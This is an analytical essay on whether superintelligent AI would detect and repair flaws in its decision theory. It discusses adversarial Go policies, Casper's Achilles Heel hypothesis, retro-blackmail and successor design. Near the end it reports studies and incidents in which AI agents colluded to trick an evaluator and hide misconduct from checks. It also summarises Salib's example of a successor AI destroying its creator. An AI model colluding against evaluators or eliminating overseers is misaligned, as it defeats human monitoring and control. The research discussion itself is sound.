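A system can perform far better than people on ordinary problems and still lose to an opponent trained to beat it, as happened in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well.

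The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it well enough to win consistently without a computer's help. Training KataGo against such attacks did not remove the underlying weakness.

The opponent resembles a predictor in that it profits from knowing how KataGo will respond. But KataGo blunders because it misjudges positions, not because of its decision theory. If it judged them correctly, its aim of winning would lead it to choose a better move. A causal agent facing retro-blackmail, by contrast, declines the patch without misjudging anything by its own standard.

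## Whether a superintelligent agent would find and fix these failures

KataGo kept its weakness through further training, but it cannot study its own defeats or write a better Go program. A superintelligent agent, meaning one that reasons better than people in almost every field, could presumably do both. It could also read everything philosophers have written about its way of making decisions. If people can see that an agent is making a mistake, a much cleverer agent would probably see it too.

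Casper challenges that expectation with the Achilles Heel hypothesis. On this hypothesis, an agent can be extremely good at achieving its goals and still have a lasting flaw in how it makes decisions, which an adversary could exploit. He defines such a flaw by four properties:

- Implantability: a system can acquire it through design or training.
- Stability: it stays in the system over time.
- Impairment: it causes bad decisions in certain unusual situations.
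- Subtlety: it does little or no harm in ordinary situations.

A flaw could last partly because it is subtle. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of utility from a typical decision but loses 1,000 once in every ten million decisions, when it meets a predictor. The flaw lowers its average utility per decision by 0.0001, or 0.01%, so training that rewards good average performance would do almost nothing to remove it.

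The flaw can arise by accident, because an engineer who picks a training method for its speed may also be deciding how the system will treat predictors. Casper argues that a program will tend towards EDT if it learns only from what actually happens, because one-boxers in Newcomb's problem actually receive more. If it also learns from imagined alternatives, it will tend towards CDT, because taking both boxes would always have brought $1,000 more. The first claim depends on what the predictor knows. Bell and colleagues' learners saw only their actual rewards, but they still came to take both boxes when the predictor knew only how likely they were to make each choice.

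Casper counts a decision theory as flawed if an agent that maximises utility would not want to commit to it in advance. A causalist who rejects this test can deny that there is anything to fix. Casper says one could refute his hypothesis by showing that people can rarely or never build highly capable systems with such flaws. His paper surveys thought experiments, so it makes these flaws plausible but does not show how common they would be. He suggests that people might use some of these flaws to help contain a dangerous system.

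### Learning about the flaw

Casper gives two reasons why a flaw might not last. One is that the agent may find out about it, perhaps by reading his paper.

A puzzle about two envelopes shows how this could help. Each envelope holds at least $8, and one holds twice as much as the other. An agent picks one at random and, before opening it, may pay $1 to swap. If its envelope holds X, the other holds either 2X or half of X. An agent that is reluctant to assign probabilities to amounts it knows nothing about may treat these two possibilities as equally likely, whatever X is. The other envelope then seems to be worth:

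½ × 2X + ½ × ½X = 1.25X

Since X is at least $8, swapping seems to gain at least $2, so the agent pays. The same calculation then favours swapping back for another $1, and so on.

The agent picked at random, so swapping can't improve its prospects. Its mistake was to treat the larger and smaller amounts as equally likely for every possible X, which no ordinary probability distribution allows. As Casper notes, such an agent could also reach the right answer from the symmetry between the envelopes. It would then have two arguments with contradictory conclusions, a clear sign of an error. A more intelligent agent should be better at finding such errors.

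A causal agent facing retro-blackmail finds no contradiction between declining a patch that would make it refuse to pay and later paying, because CDT recommends both. Knowledge is more useful against failures the agent can foresee, provided it learns of the problem while it can still commit itself to acting differently.

A commenter on *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper's post about the paper, thought that an AI that philosophical puzzles could stop would probably run into them without human help, and that an AI they barely impeded would be more worrying. The first claim is plausible for puzzles that an agent can stumble on by thinking, such as the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. It is less convincing for flaws that appear only when someone exploits them, because an agent could work successfully for years before it met a blackmailer who had its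 original code.

### Building a successor without it

Casper's other reason is that an agent could build a successor that lacks the flaw. He argues that an agent with any decision theory that is useful at all will recognise the theory's mistakes when it uses the theory to decide whether to keep it. For example, he thinks an evidential agent would switch to CDT before facing the smoking lesion problem.

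That example depends on whether switching to CDT is evidence of having the lesion. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, an agent that installs CDT can infer that it will smoke and therefore has the lesion. In the earlier example, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. EDT therefore values switching at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 and not switching at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The agent would switch only if it thought that smoking because of a rewrite was not a sign of the lesion.

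The general claim that a superintelligent agent would find and fix these failures is also too strong, because a causal agent facing retro-blackmail considers the remedy and rejects it. The claim does hold for failures the agent foresees, provided it can act early enough.

Casper also argues that if a flaw comes from unusual training, the agent may not repeat that training when it builds another system, so the flaw could disappear without anyone having noticed it. A flaw in how the agent evaluates designs would be harder to lose this way. If the agent uses CDT to choose among possible successors, it will choose one that CDT approves, however it trains them.

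### What counts as an improvement

Many writers expect a capable agent to try to improve itself whatever its goals, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. I. J. Good gave an early version of this argument in 1965. Casper includes self-enhancement and rationality among the things any agent with coherent goals has an incentive to pursue. If these writers are right, a superintelligent agent has a reason to look for flaws in its decision theory.

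*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an article accompanying a book on AI risk, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, but that they will fix whatever they currently regard as flaws. For example, a serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would not necessarily become kinder, and might well become more dangerous.

The article is about goals, but its argument also applies to decision theories if an agent uses its current theory to judge changes to that theory. A causal agent that became better at forecasting could calculate more precisely what it would lose by refusing a blackmailer, but it would still hold the blackmailer's prediction fixed when comparing paying with refusing.

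Agents that start with different decision theories may therefore end up with different ones. Before any demand arrives, an evidential agent accepts the patch against retro-blackmail and a causal agent declines it. Their successors would differ even if both agents could rewrite themselves freely at that moment. In this respect a decision theory may be more like a set of values than a belief about the world, and greater intelligence need not make agents agree.

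A causal agent and an evidential agent would probably still agree on some things. Both would want their successors to cooperate with copies made after the rewrite. They would disagree mainly about predictions and copies that already existed. Seeing the same evidence often narrows disagreements between people who start with different probabilities, but in Newcomb's problem the two agents already agree on the facts. Both correctly expect one-boxers to leave with more money. They disagree about whether to hold the prediction fixed, and further evidence about the predictor's accuracy would not resolve that.

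### Judging decision theories by argument

A philosopher who has defended CDT for years can read about retro-blackmail and decide she was wrong without first asking whether changing her mind would have good causal consequences. An agent might likewise compare decision theories by open-ended philosophical argument and adopt whichever seemed best. It could then correct a blind spot even if its current theory recommended against doing so.

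Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives a reason to think AI could become good at this kind of philosophy. Philosophy depends mostly on thinking, and working out the right answer to Newcomb's problem requires no physical experiment. Large numbers of capable AI systems could therefore make progress without waiting for experiments.

However, the lack of experiments makes it harder to tell whether an answer is right. A programmer can run a test, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line, but philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969 and remain divided. In an interview with Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, Forethought asked whether AI systems' philosophical competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. The difficulty of checking answers is one reason to expect a lag, because training a system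 to produce arguments people find convincing could make it more persuasive without making it right more often.

An agent might not be able to avoid the philosophical dispute by choosing the theory whose followers get the most utility. Clifton, an AI safety researcher, and a co-author reject this way of choosing between CDT, EDT and their rivals. One difficulty, as in Gallow's dialogue, is that one-boxers and two-boxers each succeed by their own measure. The agent would first have to decide which measure to use, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

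Designers would also have to explain to a machine what good philosophical reasoning is, and nobody has a precise account of it. If they knew a procedure that reliably solved philosophical problems, they could probably use it themselves. Without one, they have little reason to trust their program's answer. This objection may be too pessimistic, since people can often recognise a good argument that they would not have found. But an AI could make a subtle mistake that neither it nor its designers would notice.

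Designers would probably have to build in this openness to argument from the start. An agent that always does what CDT recommends could study the arguments for other theories and even predict that most philosophers would come to accept one of them. It would still use CDT to decide whether to act on that conclusion, and in retro-blackmail it would decide not to. Long reflection is also risky in a commitment race, because an agent that studies its rivals for too long may have to give way.

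### Systems that follow no single theory

A trained system may not follow a single decision theory that rules out every correction. Casper sees no special reason to expect an AI to follow one set of principles all the time. Claude Opus 4.7's answers are consistent with this, since they lean towards EDT but don't fit any one theory. Casper recommends testing systems for weaknesses instead of assuming which ones they have.

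A system with mixed principles might be easier to correct because arguments from several theories could influence it. But it could also have the weaknesses of more than one theory. Suppose it reasons causally about changes to its code and evidentially about payments. It would decline the patch against retro-blackmail, as CDT recommends, and pay the XOR blackmailer, as EDT recommends. An adversary who could affect which kind of reasoning it used, for example by rewording a problem, could choose which weakness to exploit.

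Inconsistency may cause trouble even without an adversary. Casper points out that people often handle contradictions well, but that in some formal systems a single contradiction lets one derive anything. He is unsure how an AI would cope. A system that noticed its inconsistency could try to remove it, but would need some standard for deciding which principle to keep. The article on whether AIs will fix their flaws similarly argues that an AI would have to use its other drives to reconcile conflicting ones.

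### Whether an AI would risk self-improvement

These arguments mostly assume that the agent wants to improve itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reason not to, because a more capable successor could threaten it the way a superintelligent AI could threaten people.

In one of Salib's examples, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI starts dismantling its creator's hardware, and destroys its creator when the creator tries to stop it. Giving the new AI a copy of the original goal may not help. If each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two are competitors, and the more capable one has a reason to eliminate the other. The first AI could avoid that conflict by having both work towards the same combined total. Salib still argues that most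 of the difficulties people face in controlling AI also apply to an AI that modifies itself.

Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising that an improved system could be dangerous, and making sure that such a system shares its goals. An AI that could improve itself before it recognised the danger might go ahead. One that recognised the danger but couldn't yet ensure shared goals would have reason to wait, and Salib considers safer orders like this much more likely. He therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were up to the AIs. He also argues that AIs could resist an arms race together, because they can find ways to cooperate that people cannot.

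The risk that a successor would not keep its goal may not deter an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose the agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal as it is, while a successor would achieve 1,000 if it kept the goal and nothing if it didn't. The agent should build the successor if the chance of keeping the goal is above 10%. Salib's argument therefore holds only if the agent seriously doubts that the successor would keep the goal, or if success would bring only a modest gain.

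Repairing a decision theory need not make an agent much more powerful, so it may involve less of the danger that Salib describes. But the benefit may also be small. Suppose the trading agent has $10 billion and thinks there is a 1% chance that a blackmailer will ever take $100 million from it. A perfect repair is worth $1 million, or one ten-thousandth of its wealth. If a faulty repair would cost it everything, it should accept the repair only if the chance of a fault is below 1 in 10,000. A flaw that rarely does harm is hard to notice and gives the agent little reason to risk a repair.

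### Extortion and cooperation

A blackmailer who found a demand that one agent would accept could try it on every copy of that agent, since the copies would share its weakness. If the agents managed money or infrastructure for other people, those people would bear the loss.

A poor decision theory could also stop AI systems from cooperating, although it may matter less when they can read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a program called CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. With the earlier payoffs, two CliqueBots score 2 each. A player who replaced one with a different program would score at most 1, because the remaining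 CliqueBot would defect. But CliqueBot would also defect against a program with different code that behaved identically.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", doesn't need the other program to have identical code. It searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two DupocBots cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. A short enough proof that both will cooperate would lead both to do so, and by Critch's version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, such a proof exists. Löb's theorem is also what keeps an agent from crossing the Troll Bridge.

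CDT can recommend submitting DupocBot, because if the other player has also submitted one, choosing DupocBot causes that program to cooperate and earns 2, whereas choosing a program that always defects earns 1. CDT's problem returns if the other player has already decided what to do by studying an earlier version of the agent's code, because submitting a new program can't change that decision. Reading code also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since if both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by changing programs alone.

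Duclaux and colleagues are more worried about AI systems cooperating when they shouldn't. People may use one AI to check another, and the checks would fail if the two worked together to hide misconduct, so an agent that cooperates better with other AIs is not always safer for people. Duclaux and colleagues found in experiments that giving programs more information about each other increased the amount of cooperation that was stable, and also increased cooperation in a simulated population where successful strategies became more common. They also point to reports on incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

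### Errors that successors inherit

An agent that is free to design its successor can still pass its own weakness in bargaining on to it. Suppose two agents can share $10. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The second agent has resolved to reject anything below $9.99. A causal agent making the proposal offers $9.99 and keeps one cent.

The causal agent might instead build a successor that never offers more than $5. This would work if the other agent had not yet studied the successor and would adjust its policy to that limit. But suppose the other agent had already set its policy by predicting, from the causal agent's code, what kind of successor the causal agent would build. The causal agent treats that policy as fixed, so it expects with certainty that a successor offering $5 would get nothing. It therefore builds one that offers $9.99, as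 the other agent predicted.

Son of CDT's cut-off date would lead later generations to make the same offer. Each would earn one cent from a deal in which an even split would bring $5. If the agent were bargaining for people, those people would lose almost everything they could have gained from such deals.

### Whether a causal superintelligence would do well anyway

One view is that a superintelligence that shared people's goals would almost certainly do well even if it started with CDT. If it were the first of its kind, no other agent could exploit it, and it could replace itself with a better successor before a rival appeared. To secure a good long-term future, it would probably have to stop anyone from building an AI that could threaten it. If it could do that, predictors would pose little danger to it.

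This argument depends on one system getting far enough ahead. If several comparable systems appeared within a short time, a causal agent might face a rival before it had replaced itself. Even after replacing itself, it would still be vulnerable to predictions based on its original code, so someone who had kept a copy could blackmail it. The optimistic view seems reasonable for an agent that has no serious rivals and whose original code nobody else has, but much less so otherwise.

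Another argument for optimism is that a rival would have trouble deciding which agents to exploit. It might refuse fair deals to every agent that a causal reasoner had helped to create, but some of the people who build AI probably reason causally, so this policy would apply to almost any AI, even one that started with a different decision theory. A rival that used ancestry to choose its targets more selectively could make mistakes, and an agent might hide its origins.

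But in the $10 game, the rival only needs to predict whether an agent will offer $9.99. It doesn't need to know who built the agent. If the agent would hold out for an even split, the rival has no reason to insist on more. Hiding the original code would therefore help a causal agent's successor only if the rival had no other way to learn how the successor behaves.

A head start may not prevent every loss. Some people think an agent should cooperate with similar reasoners so far away that neither can affect the other. A causal agent would see no reason to do this, and neither would its successors, because rewriting itself could not influence those distant reasoners. How much the agent would lose by not cooperating depends on whether such cooperation is possible, which a causalist would deny.

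Designers could reduce the danger by giving a causal agent a limited task. They could restrict its reasoning to events that are reasonably likely and close in space and time, and prevent it from rewriting itself freely. It would then be less likely to consider distant blackmailers or build successors that mishandle them. The designers would still need to understand these failures well enough to know which kinds of reasoning to restrict.
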